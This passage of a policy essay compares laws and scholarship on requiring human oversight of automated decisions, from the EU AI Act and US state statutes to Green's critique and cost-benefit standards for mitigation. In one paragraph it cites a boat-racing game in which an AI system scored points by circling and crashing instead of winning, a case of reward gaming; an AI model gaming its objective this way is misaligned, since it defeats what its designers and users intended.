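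The scoring also avoids the circular reasoning that can undermine a leftover-risk assessment, because the measures required at a given level, including human involvement, do not change the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision. Article 22, by contrast, does not cover decisions with real human involvement. The questionnaire is less cautious about missing information, because assessors who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this can lower the level and remove the requirement for human involvement.

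### Two people for a biometric match

Most requirements in the EU AI Act's oversight article scale with risk, but the fifth paragraph sets a fixed rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A provider cannot avoid this check by showing that its software is very accurate.

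The European Commission's current text of Article 14(5) makes a wide exception to the two-person requirement, which does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force cannot exempt itself, and the article's general oversight requirements still apply. But someone who defends the two-person check on grounds of liberty would want it most in these areas, because a false match there could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

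### Criminal justice and health care in American states

American legislators have mostly acted sector by sector. Khan sorts their laws and bills by how much they require of the person, as the following table shows.

| Type in Khan's classification | What the law or bill requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia's HB 1642, on criminal justice |
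| Worker-in-command | Workers can reject, modify or override the output | California's SB 1011, a bill on critical infrastructure |
| Greater weight for workers' evaluation | A person gathers independent evidence | California's SB 947, a bill on employment decisions |
| Protected functions and decisions | AI may not take over a named task | Texas's SB 815, on health benefit denials |

Khan classifies Virginia's law with Kentucky's because both require little of the reviewer, but the two laws differ on when a person must take part. In Kentucky, whether a person must review depends on the use and its risk, while Virginia requires a person every time.

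The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers decisions on pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, among others. The judicial officer or other person responsible must make these decisions, and none may go ahead "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge an AI recommendation by any means the law already permits. The governor proposed the human oversight requirement when returning the bill to legislators, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), published by an association of court reporters.

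An earlier draft of the same section of Virginia's code would have required a qualified person to approve AI recommendations on matters such as parole before anyone used them, and a record of each recommendation and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. The final law requires neither. A judge who follows a risk score in every case complies with its wording as long as the judge makes the decision, so McDougle's concern about predictions remains largely unaddressed. A 2026 bill in Washington State addresses that concern more directly. Khan reports that it would bar schools from disciplining students on the basis of predicted scores unless a person has investigated independently.

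Under Washington's new health insurance law, AI may approve a request for prior authorisation under certain conditions, but only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may deny one as medically unnecessary. Prior authorisation is the process in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Khan calls the law HB 5395, but it is a Senate bill, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026). It passed both chambers with no votes against, and most of it took effect on 11 June 2026. The legislature complained that patients often cannot tell who decides on their coverage, and it stated that licensed professionals should "remain responsible" for these decisions. This argument is about who answers for a decision, so it would apply even if the software were always right.

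Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* includes the law in its list. Another law on the list requires anyone reviewing an adverse decision to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on any other source, so the reviewer must do more than sign off on the decision.

Texas passed the strictest of the three laws. Senate Bill 815 of 2025 applies to companies that assess for insurers whether a treatment is medically necessary. It bars them from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". According to the Texas Legislature's official analysis, *S.B. 815*, they may still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection, and the change applies from January 2026.

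The drafting history suggests that the Texas law is narrower than the outright prohibition on using algorithms to deny health benefits that Khan describes. A stricter version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred systems from suggesting, recommending or assisting in a denial. Legislators left those words out of the final law, so software can probably still flag a questionable request for a doctor. The word "partly" in the law leaves some doubt, because a doctor who adopts the software's recommendation without thinking has arguably let it make part of the decision.

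### A person by default

California's Senate Bill 833, proposed in 2025, would require human oversight by default, rather than only after an assessment found risks that other measures could not reasonably mitigate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) analyses a version in which state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure would need a person to monitor the system in real time and approve any action before it took effect. If an agency's oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would have to review the system's actions periodically instead, while continuing to monitor it in real time.

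The agency therefore starts by requiring human approval and turns to another measure only if approval disrupts the work. This order matters most when there is little evidence about the risk. Suppose a state agency wants AI to control the gates of a dam, but its tests of the system are inconclusive. A leftover-risk rule might not require approval, because it does so only once someone has established a significant risk. Under SB 833, an operator has to approve each movement of the gates until the agency shows that this disrupts the work.

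The committee's analysis supports the default with examples of AI systems that behaved in ways their designers had not expected. In one, a system trained on a boat-racing game scored more points by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. An assessor cannot put a probability on behaviour that nobody has thought of. This is an argument from error, but about errors the assessment leaves out, so a good test result does not fully answer it.

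The exception is weak because it depends on how disruptive prior approval would be, regardless of how dangerous a mistake would be. Software that balances an electricity grid may have to act within a fraction of a second, so prior approval would be impossible however much harm a mistake could do. Periodic review might then find the mistake only after it had caused a blackout. A better exception would also require the substitute to control the risk about as well as prior approval would. The bill does require an annual assessment of the system's risks and of any changes needed to its oversight, but the staff who oversee the system would carry it out.

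Defaults of this kind fit the argument from error better than the argument from dignity. If a claimant is entitled to a hearing, a heavy workload is a poor reason to replace that hearing with a quarterly check of a sample of cases. Nobody has a comparable claim to a hearing over the position of a dam gate, so a substitute that keeps people equally safe does not deprive them of anything.

### The UK committee's mixture of bans and risk tests

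*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee, which consists of members of both houses of Parliament, wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI outright and regulate the others according to risk. Its examples of harm include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

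The Joint Committee on Human Rights did not treat human review as sufficient. The contents of its report list the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. The committee also thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer emotions and due diligence duties for developers, which a reviewer at the end of the process cannot carry out for them.

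In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, stressed redress for individual decisions and said people should know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them. Using any right to a human decision depends on this knowledge, since claimants who do not know that software refused them have no reason to ask for an official. The government had two months to respond, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

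### When the guaranteed human decides worse

The hardest objection to this view is that a person may decide worse than the software. Suppose officials working without software would wrongly refuse 300 households a year, while the software would wrongly refuse 50. Requiring human decisions would then put another 250 households at risk of losing their homes. Appealing to dignity does little for those households, because an agency hardly respects people by exposing them to a mistake it could have avoided, and a tired or prejudiced official may not listen to them anyway.

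Supporters can reply that the official does not have to work without the software. If the software approves claims by itself and an official sees only its proposed refusals, the official can reverse a wrongful refusal but cannot add one. As long as the agency keeps its technical safeguards, the number of wrongful refusals then cannot exceed the software's 50, however poor the official's judgement. Washington's law allows this arrangement for health insurance. Officials will reverse some correct refusals, so the agency will pay claims it should not, but that cost falls on the agency rather than on the families the rule protects.

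This reply works only where a mistake in the person's favour does little harm to anyone else. Computer Weekly's article on the British bill mentions decisions about who is next in line for a liver transplant. A doctor who moves one patient up the list moves another down, so review cannot help one patient without setting another back. In parole, releasing the wrong prisoner can endanger others. In these cases, a supporter of mandatory human decisions has to show from measured performance that the reviewer makes outcomes better, or at least not much worse.

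Another answer is to let the affected person choose. Some claimants would prefer the more accurate software, and others would want to explain themselves to an official even at a higher risk of error. A right to request a human accommodates both. This right is least helpful to people who do not understand the letter or are afraid of the agency, so a fixed rule requiring human review is still useful for refusals that could leave a family homeless.

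The person can still examine riskier cases more closely. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and accepts lighter approaches for the rest (EDPS, 2026). For example, a list can require an official to decide every refusal, while the assessment shows whether a file needs ten minutes or an hour.

For some decisions, the objection is strong enough that a person should not be required to make them. If software allocated transplants with far fewer deaths than doctors did, and letting doctors override it led to more deaths, requiring a doctor to decide would sacrifice lives to give patients a hearing. A doctor could still explain the result, hear patients' objections and send suspected errors back for correction, but would not have the final say. Anyone who considers a doctor's final say essential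 has to accept the additional deaths.

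## The view that a human reviewer should not count as a safeguard until tested

Sceptics want evidence that a human reviewer does some good before counting one as a safeguard, whereas both views so far assume it. Many laws assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but sceptics consider the evidence for this weak. They think a reviewer who catches few mistakes can also do harm. The reviewer's presence reassures legislators and the public about software that nobody should be using, and when something goes wrong, the official who signed gets the blame, even though they may have been the person least able to prevent it.

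Sceptics therefore give a reviewer no credit in a risk assessment until somebody has tested how well the reviewer performs. In the invented housing benefit example, one assessor assumed that an official would catch eight in ten wrong refusals, which cut the expected number from 400 a year to 80. A sceptic would ask what that assumption was based on and, without a test, leave the figure at 400. This is stricter than ignoring human review only when deciding whether the trigger applies, because sceptics also ignore untested review later, when the agency judges whether the arrangement is safe enough to use.

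### Green's survey of 41 policies

The legal argument draws heavily on the work of Ben Green of the University of Michigan. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight policy guidance documents, and ten documents on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

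Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Most of these let people ask for human intervention after the decision. Another fourteen stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. These include Canada's directive and material from New Jersey's courts saying that a pretrial risk score does not replace the judge's discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, meaning that reviewers should understand how the system works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh its advice against everything else they know about the case.

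Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that research does not support them. An organisation can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, and people with real discretion often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Green also complains that none of the seven stricter documents defines "meaningful". The Illinois bill on meaningful human review has since defined it in terms of the reviewers' training, understanding and authority, so an agency could meet the definition without knowing how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

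The second flaw is that requiring human oversight can legitimise a bad system. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about fairness still apply.

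*Loomis* is good evidence for the charge that requiring human oversight legitimises the use of the software, because the court made its permission depend on the judge's discretion. The charge is harder to prove for the policies as a whole, because a legislature that dropped its human requirement might have let agencies use the same software with no reviewer. Green found the documents by searching, so the counts of 20, 14 and 7 show which approaches exist but are a poor guide to how common each one is in law.

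One of Green's objections would apply even if reviewers were excellent. Reviewers could correct false matches in police facial recognition, for instance, but someone who opposes mass surveillance would still object to an accurate system. Better review might even make such a system harder to oppose. Testing reviewers cannot settle whether the police should have the system at all.

### Proof before adoption

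Green proposes a two-stage process that puts the burden of proof on agencies. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If it wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that people can carry out the planned oversight and that the combination improves decisions.

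For housing benefit, this would probably mean dividing decisions between software and officials. Whether a household's income is below a limit is mostly a matter of applying a rule, so well-tested software could decide it with little human involvement. Whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline takes discretion. Green would leave that decision to officials, and would let software advise them only if it were trustworthy and research showed that its advice helped.

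An agency can gather such evidence before it puts any claimant at risk. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then running them with the staff who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether officials override the software more often for one racial group than for another.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A council could reject the benefits software even if the reviewers had passed their test. Requiring approval gives residents a say, but it adds delay, and councillors may be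 no better than officials at judging an error rate.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a competent official and fairly accurate software can work badly together because of a habit of thought they call the MABA-MABA trap. The letters stand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", after the lists that engineers have used since 1951 to divide work between people and machines. In the original list, which dealt with air traffic control, Paul Fitts gave machines the routine, repetitive tasks and credited people with a talent for improvising.

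The lists contain some truth, which makes the trap easy to fall into. Adding a human to software creates a new system with its own weaknesses, so a legislator who adds a flexible human because software seems rigid can't count on getting the strengths of both. People who watch a machine do their old job lose practice at it and tend to defer to the machine. They can also slow it down or bring in prejudices that it did not have.

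Taking back control from a machine can make things worse, as it did on the American destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017. The ship's new navigation system had proved unreliable, so the captain ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this switched off safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the crew noticing. The screens showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

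Crootof and colleagues want legislators to regulate the human and the algorithm as one system, and to state what the person in it is for. They do not argue for or against leaving decisions to algorithms. They identify nine roles the person can have, which can overlap. The examples in the table apply these roles to the benefits agency.

| Role | Purpose | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
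| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that do not suit the case | An official spots a misread payslip |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A manager suspends all refusals after a data fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | An official listens to a plea for an exception |
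| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A named official answers for each refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Every letter carries a signature |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Refusals wait a day for approval |
| "Warm body" | Preserve jobs | The agency keeps its caseworkers |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Staff help claimants with the online form |

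This list helps in applying the leftover-risk rule because only some of the roles reduce risk. Corrective and resilience roles do if the person performs them well, and friction may if the delay gives someone time to notice a fault. Correction and resilience also need different tests. An agency can measure correction by counting the planted mistakes that officials find in old files, but to test resilience it needs a drill in which the software fails. An official who listens to claimants may be worth having even without catching any mistakes, so the argument from dignity holds despite the sceptics' objections. But the agency cannot subtract anything from its 400 wrongful refusals for having such an official.

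### The moral crumple zone

Sceptics distrust the accountability role most. M. C. Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when such a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame instead protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it.

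One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down after its operators took steps that uncovered the core. Crootof and colleagues explain that the operators made these apparent mistakes while responding to mechanical failures using misleading instruments. The control room showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the core. Better-trained operators might have done better, but the designers had not given them the information they needed most.

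Green describes the same pattern after Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the police investigation. So did the police chief, who told a television programme that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective was partly to blame, since the match was clearly wrong and a proper investigation would have required more than a match. But the department's leaders chose to give detectives a tool with that record.

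In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the American law professor Charlotte Tschider proposes a regulatory scheme that shifts liability from the operator, the human in the loop, to the humans outside it. She stresses that people make choices at every step of building an AI product, from selecting the data to testing and tuning the result. Injured people have trouble holding them to account, partly because contracts limit developers' liability and several organisations may stand between the developer and the harm. At the benefits agency, liability would fall on the provider that never tested its software on self-employed claimants before it fell on the official who approved a refusal.

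Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, proposes a more cautious test for fault-based civil liability, using Spain and France as case studies. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), a signature is not enough to put an operator at fault. What matters is whether the operator could really control the process and whether they used that control. Silva Urdaneta sets four conditions for effective control:

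- access to the relevant information;
- a working understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

An official may formally meet the last condition but fail the third if they have three minutes per file and a manager who marks down anyone who overrules the software. Logs of what the official saw and did help prove this in court, but Silva Urdaneta treats them as evidence, not as a form of control.

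Poor oversight alone does not make anyone liable, because the claimant has to show that it caused the loss. This is difficult if a careful official might have missed the mistake too. For such cases, Silva Urdaneta allows for the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court can compensate someone for losing a chance of a better outcome. If the official lacked control, liability does not pass automatically to the agency or the provider. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

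This is fairer than blaming whoever is nearest, and arguably fairer than always blaming the developer. But a family may have to work out the dealings between an agency and its supplier before it knows whom to sue. Tschider's approach would spare claimants some of that work, but it could let off an operator who had the time, information and authority to act and did not bother.

### Doubts among financial regulators

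Some regulators now share part of this scepticism. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials warned in May 2026 that having people check individual outputs was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted financial firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before adopting the technology. The article attributes these doubts to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, though an earlier version named IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

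At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers said AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Members of an advisory group thought keeping a person in the loop might become "increasingly strained", according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference in Portugal that AI was accelerating and had already surprised central banks that spring (Breeden, 2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she called relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do "unlikely to be realistic" and said firms might need more sophisticated governance.

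The FSB published draft advice the same month. The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of human oversight in it, including direct approval of every decision and human handling of exceptions only. Firms would choose among them according to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this advice to the limits of human review at scale.

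The financial regulators doubt that people can keep up with the number and speed of the decisions, whereas Green doubts that people judge algorithms well even when they have time. Green would hold back a system until there is evidence that the oversight works, while the regulators mostly look for other ways to control systems that firms already use. A sceptic should treat those substitutes as strictly as human reviewers. A second AI system that monitors the first may miss the same mistakes, so a bank should test it too before counting it as a safeguard.

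### When the answer is not to deploy

The rule requires a person to take part if a significant risk remains after other measures. A sceptic would object that the agency should first test whether that person reduces the risk. Suppose the agency's technical fixes fail and the software would still wrongly refuse 400 households a year, four times what the agency considers acceptable. A careless reading of the rule would let the agency go ahead once it assigned an official to the refusals, even though nobody knows whether the official would catch 300 of the mistakes or 30. In the sceptic's view, the agency should not use the software for refusals until it finds out.

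Green similarly argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they rely on people to override it often, they should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot improve it enough. On this view, an algorithm that fails its assessment would normally not be deployed.

Refusing to deploy has costs too, because the agency still has to decide the claims somehow. In the earlier example, officials working without software would wrongly refuse 300 households a year. That is better than 400, so the agency is right to reject the software. Now suppose the fixes bring the software down to 200. It still exceeds the agency's limit of 100, but rejecting it means going back to officials who make 300 such mistakes:

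300 − 200 = 100 more households wrongly refused each year.

A fixed limit on risk can therefore do harm if nobody applies it to the existing process. In this second case, the agency could use the arrangement described earlier, in which the software approves claims by itself and an official can only cancel its proposed refusals. The agency would report the figure as 200 and lower it only after a test showed what the official catches.

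Michigan's experience gives some support to both sides. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, and if they failed to answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 per cent of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so review may not explain the whole gap. Still, giving untested reviewers no credit at all will sometimes underestimate them. But a 44 per cent error rate is appalling for a process that takes people's wages. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, but figures like these were a reason to suspend the system until it worked.

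Green accepts that rejecting all algorithms would be unwise, and adds that an agency that rejects one can still make other changes. The benefits agency could hire more officials, simplify its forms, or use the software only to approve claims while it tests its reviewers on old files. It should also set a date for deciding about refusals, because a family that waits months for an answer can lose its home even if no one has refused its claim.

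## What "reasonably mitigated" can mean

Under a leftover-risk rule, the number of risks that reach a human reviewer depends on how hard an organisation must first try to remove them by other means. A benefits agency that may stop after one cheap correction to its software leaves more wrongful refusals for its officials to catch than one that must keep improving the software until nothing more is possible. The phrase "reasonably mitigated" does not specify when an organisation may stop. Judges, engineers and regulators have proposed several stopping points, most of them without AI in mind.

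### As far as technology allows

The strictest standard requires every technically feasible measure that reduces the risk, regardless of cost. The European Commission once insisted on a similar standard for medical devices, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) cite that episode in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* to warn against doing the same for AI.

EU law required manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". The international standard on managing these risks let them consider cost, but told them to give safety much more weight. The European Commission objected in 2010, and ISO then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about how far manufacturers had to reduce risks before they could sell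 a product. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document, so it seems that at least some manufacturers kept weighing costs where the regulator wouldn't see it.

A developer can nearly always run another test or add another filter, and a duty to do everything feasible gives it no principled way to decide when to stop. Fraser and Bello y Villarino grant that the duty has symbolic force, because it warns companies against always choosing the less expensive option when in doubt.

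### Cost against benefit

American negligence law supplies the best-known formula for weighing cost against benefit. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to report the leak. Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept someone there, and reduced the question to three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

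B < P × L.

With a 1 in 100 chance of $50,000 in damage, the expected loss is $500. A precaution that would prevent it is required if it costs $400 but not if it costs $600. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost is compared with the reduction in expected loss. Hand concluded that in a busy wartime harbour it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours. That precaution was a human overseer, so the formula applies to human oversight as readily as to technical safeguards.

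Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that judges in common-law countries consider how likely and severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how much those precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. Very low speed limits, for example, would save lives but make cars nearly pointless. Judges seldom weigh these factors numerically and mostly look for precautions that are obviously too little or too much for the risk.

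A plain comparison of the cost of prevention with the harm prevented gives a dollar of each the same weight. Economists like this because a stricter rule makes society spend more on preventing harm than the harm costs. But it also lets an organisation knowingly leave a harm in place because preventing it would cost slightly more than the harm, even though the organisation keeps the saving and somebody else is harmed.

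### Gross disproportion

British safety law gives more weight to reducing a risk than to the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Its leading case, from 1949, concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road gave way. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary, the mine owner had an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of such roads, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal considered that phrase narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and was excused only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

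The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, turned the ruling into a calculation. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an organisation may leave out a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

A factor of one would give the plain cost-benefit test. HSE thinks the factor should rise with the risk but has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, so these figures are best treated as illustrations.

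The lack of a formula creates uncertainty. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written with the nuclear industry and its regulators, acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects. An AI provider would face more uncertainty than nuclear engineers, who at least have decades of comparable cases.

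### The state of the art and "reasonable means"

An organisation could also stop adding mitigations once it has done what competent organisations already do. The European Commission's draft request for AI standards defined the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. The definition did not necessarily include research still at the experimental stage. By this standard, a provider of benefits software would have to use an established technique for reading foreign payslips, but probably not one that a university laboratory published last month.

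Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this definition nearly circular, because it is unclear whether technical standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, the term has come to mean roughly good current practice in the industry, and an industry can make its own practice less strict. They cite Google, which in early 2023 planned to "recalibrate" the AI risk it would accept so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. HSE guards against this by warning its inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough.

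The GDPR's *Recital 94 Consultation of the Supervisory Authority*, published on gdpr-info.eu, covers the processing of personal data that would create a high risk without safeguards. An organisation that believes it cannot mitigate that risk "by reasonable means in terms of available technologies and costs of implementation" should consult the data protection regulator before it starts. This is very close to the condition that other measures cannot reasonably mitigate a risk, but it leads to a consultation and does not require a human reviewer. Greece's regulator, the HDPA, asks for detailed reasons why the organisation cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level and why it still needs to process the data.

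The recital sets no limit on cost. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection and AI, interprets similar wording in Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR. It argues that organisations need not pay an excessive price for a very small reduction in risk, but cannot reject a measure merely because it is expensive. It also argues that they must keep up with technology but need not advance it, and that they may have to give up the processing if no proven safeguard makes the risk acceptable.

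### Which standard the EU AI Act sets

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote in 2023, when the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament each had a draft of Article 9 on risk management. The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Parliament's draft required them to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to weigh measures against the system's benefits. Its test for the remaining risk was whether someone could "reasonably" judge it acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's draft and suggested gross disproportion as a possible compromise. They thought "as far as technically feasible" was workable only if the references to reasonableness elsewhere in the article softened it.

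The final Act kept the Parliament's phrase about feasibility but dropped the weighing of risks against benefits and the word "reasonably" before "judged". Lawyers still disagree about what this means. Some commentators on the draft already thought a risk was acceptable if the benefits clearly outweighed it, within limits that did not depend on how much risk the provider was willing to take. Some commentators on the final text believe a provider may stop once the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents, since the Act also aims to support innovation. Others think a provider may stop only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. They also disagree about whether a system's usefulness can offset its risks, because medical device law mentions a benefit-risk ratio and Article 9 does not.

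Gross disproportion seems to fit the final wording best. A plain cost-benefit test would give little effect to the words "technically feasible", which do not mention cost. But a measure that cost millions to prevent a single wrongful refusal would be hard to call "appropriate and targeted", as Article 9 also requires. The case is not conclusive, since the Act sets no disproportion factor. The feasibility wording also covers only design and development, while controls for the remaining risks are required "where appropriate". A provider might therefore have to retrain a model even at a cost that would excuse it from adding a filter.

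The choice of standard also matters for Article 9(3), which limits risk management to risks that design or information may "reasonably" mitigate. If "reasonably" is read as a cost-benefit test, a provider could exclude a hazard from its risk management entirely because fixing it would cost slightly more than the benefit.

### The same software under three standards

An invented example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Software decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 2,000 of them, at an average loss of $1,500 per household, or $3 million in total. The table gives yearly figures for three measures the provider could take. Each row counts only what that measure adds to those above it.

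| Measure | Cost | Wrongful refusals prevented | Loss prevented | Cost ÷ loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct the income records | $0.4m | 1,000 | $1.5m | 0.27 |
| B: retrain the model on foreign payslips | $0.9m | 400 | $0.6m | 1.5 |
| C: link the software to employers' payrolls | $5m | 500 | $0.75m | 6.7 |

A cost-benefit test requires only measure A, because B and C cost more than the losses they prevent. That leaves 1,000 wrongful refusals. A gross disproportion test with a factor of three requires A and B, which leaves 600. A technical feasibility test requires all three, which leaves 100. If 500 wrongful refusals a year count as a significant risk, the agency needs human review under the first two tests but not the third.

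A weaker duty to fix the system therefore passes more risk to reviewers. Under the cost-benefit test, officials have to find ten times as many wrongful refusals as would remain under technical feasibility. The provider saves $5.9 million by leaving out B and C, while the agency pays for the officials and the families depend on how many mistakes those officials catch. Technical feasibility, however, leaves the last 100 households without a reviewer, so anyone who wants both thorough repair and a human check has to lower the threshold or put refusals on a fixed list.

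The disproportion factor matters as much as the choice of standard. Measure B is required at a factor of 1.5 or more, and measure C at about 6.7 or more. HSE's factor of 2 for low risks to the public gives the same result as a factor of 3. With its factor of 10 for high risks, the provider has to take all three measures and the agency no longer needs a reviewer. Whether gross disproportion leads to human review here therefore depends on how serious a risk losing housing benefit is.

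The result also depends on whether the assessor judges the measures separately or as a package. Together they cost $6.3 million and prevent losses of $2.85 million, a ratio of 2.2, so the package passes a test that allows costs of up to three times the losses prevented, although measure C alone fails it. HSE tells inspectors to compare options with the present situation and to expect the combination that leaves the least risk, as long as its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Someone could use that guidance to demand measure C. Judging each measure by what it adds is more informative, because in the combined figures measure A's success at low cost hides how little C achieves for its price.

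### Whether human review counts as another measure

If human review counts as one of the other measures, the test for requiring it becomes circular. Counting it also distorts the choice of repairs, because a worthwhile repair can look too expensive when a reviewer is assumed to be in place.

Suppose the provider has taken measure A, and the agency assumes that an official will catch 60 per cent of the remaining 1,000 wrongful refusals. Of the 400 that measure B would prevent, the official would supposedly have caught 240 anyway, so B gets credit for only 160:

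$900,000 ÷ (160 × $1,500) = 3.75.

With a factor of three, measure B is no longer required. The agency has replaced a technical fix with an official whose checking it has not tested, and if that official actually catches 10 per cent of the mistakes, 900 households wrongly lose their benefit. An assessor can avoid this by deciding which technical measures are required before considering human review.

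Sometimes no human reviewer could check an AI's output. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns in pixels that doctors cannot see. Asking a doctor to verify those patterns makes the burden B in Hand's formula practically infinite, so leaving out the check is arguably not negligent. Htin proposes defining the developer's burden as the cost of following a recognised risk management standard, and the deployer's as the cost of designing the work around what people can actually notice and do.

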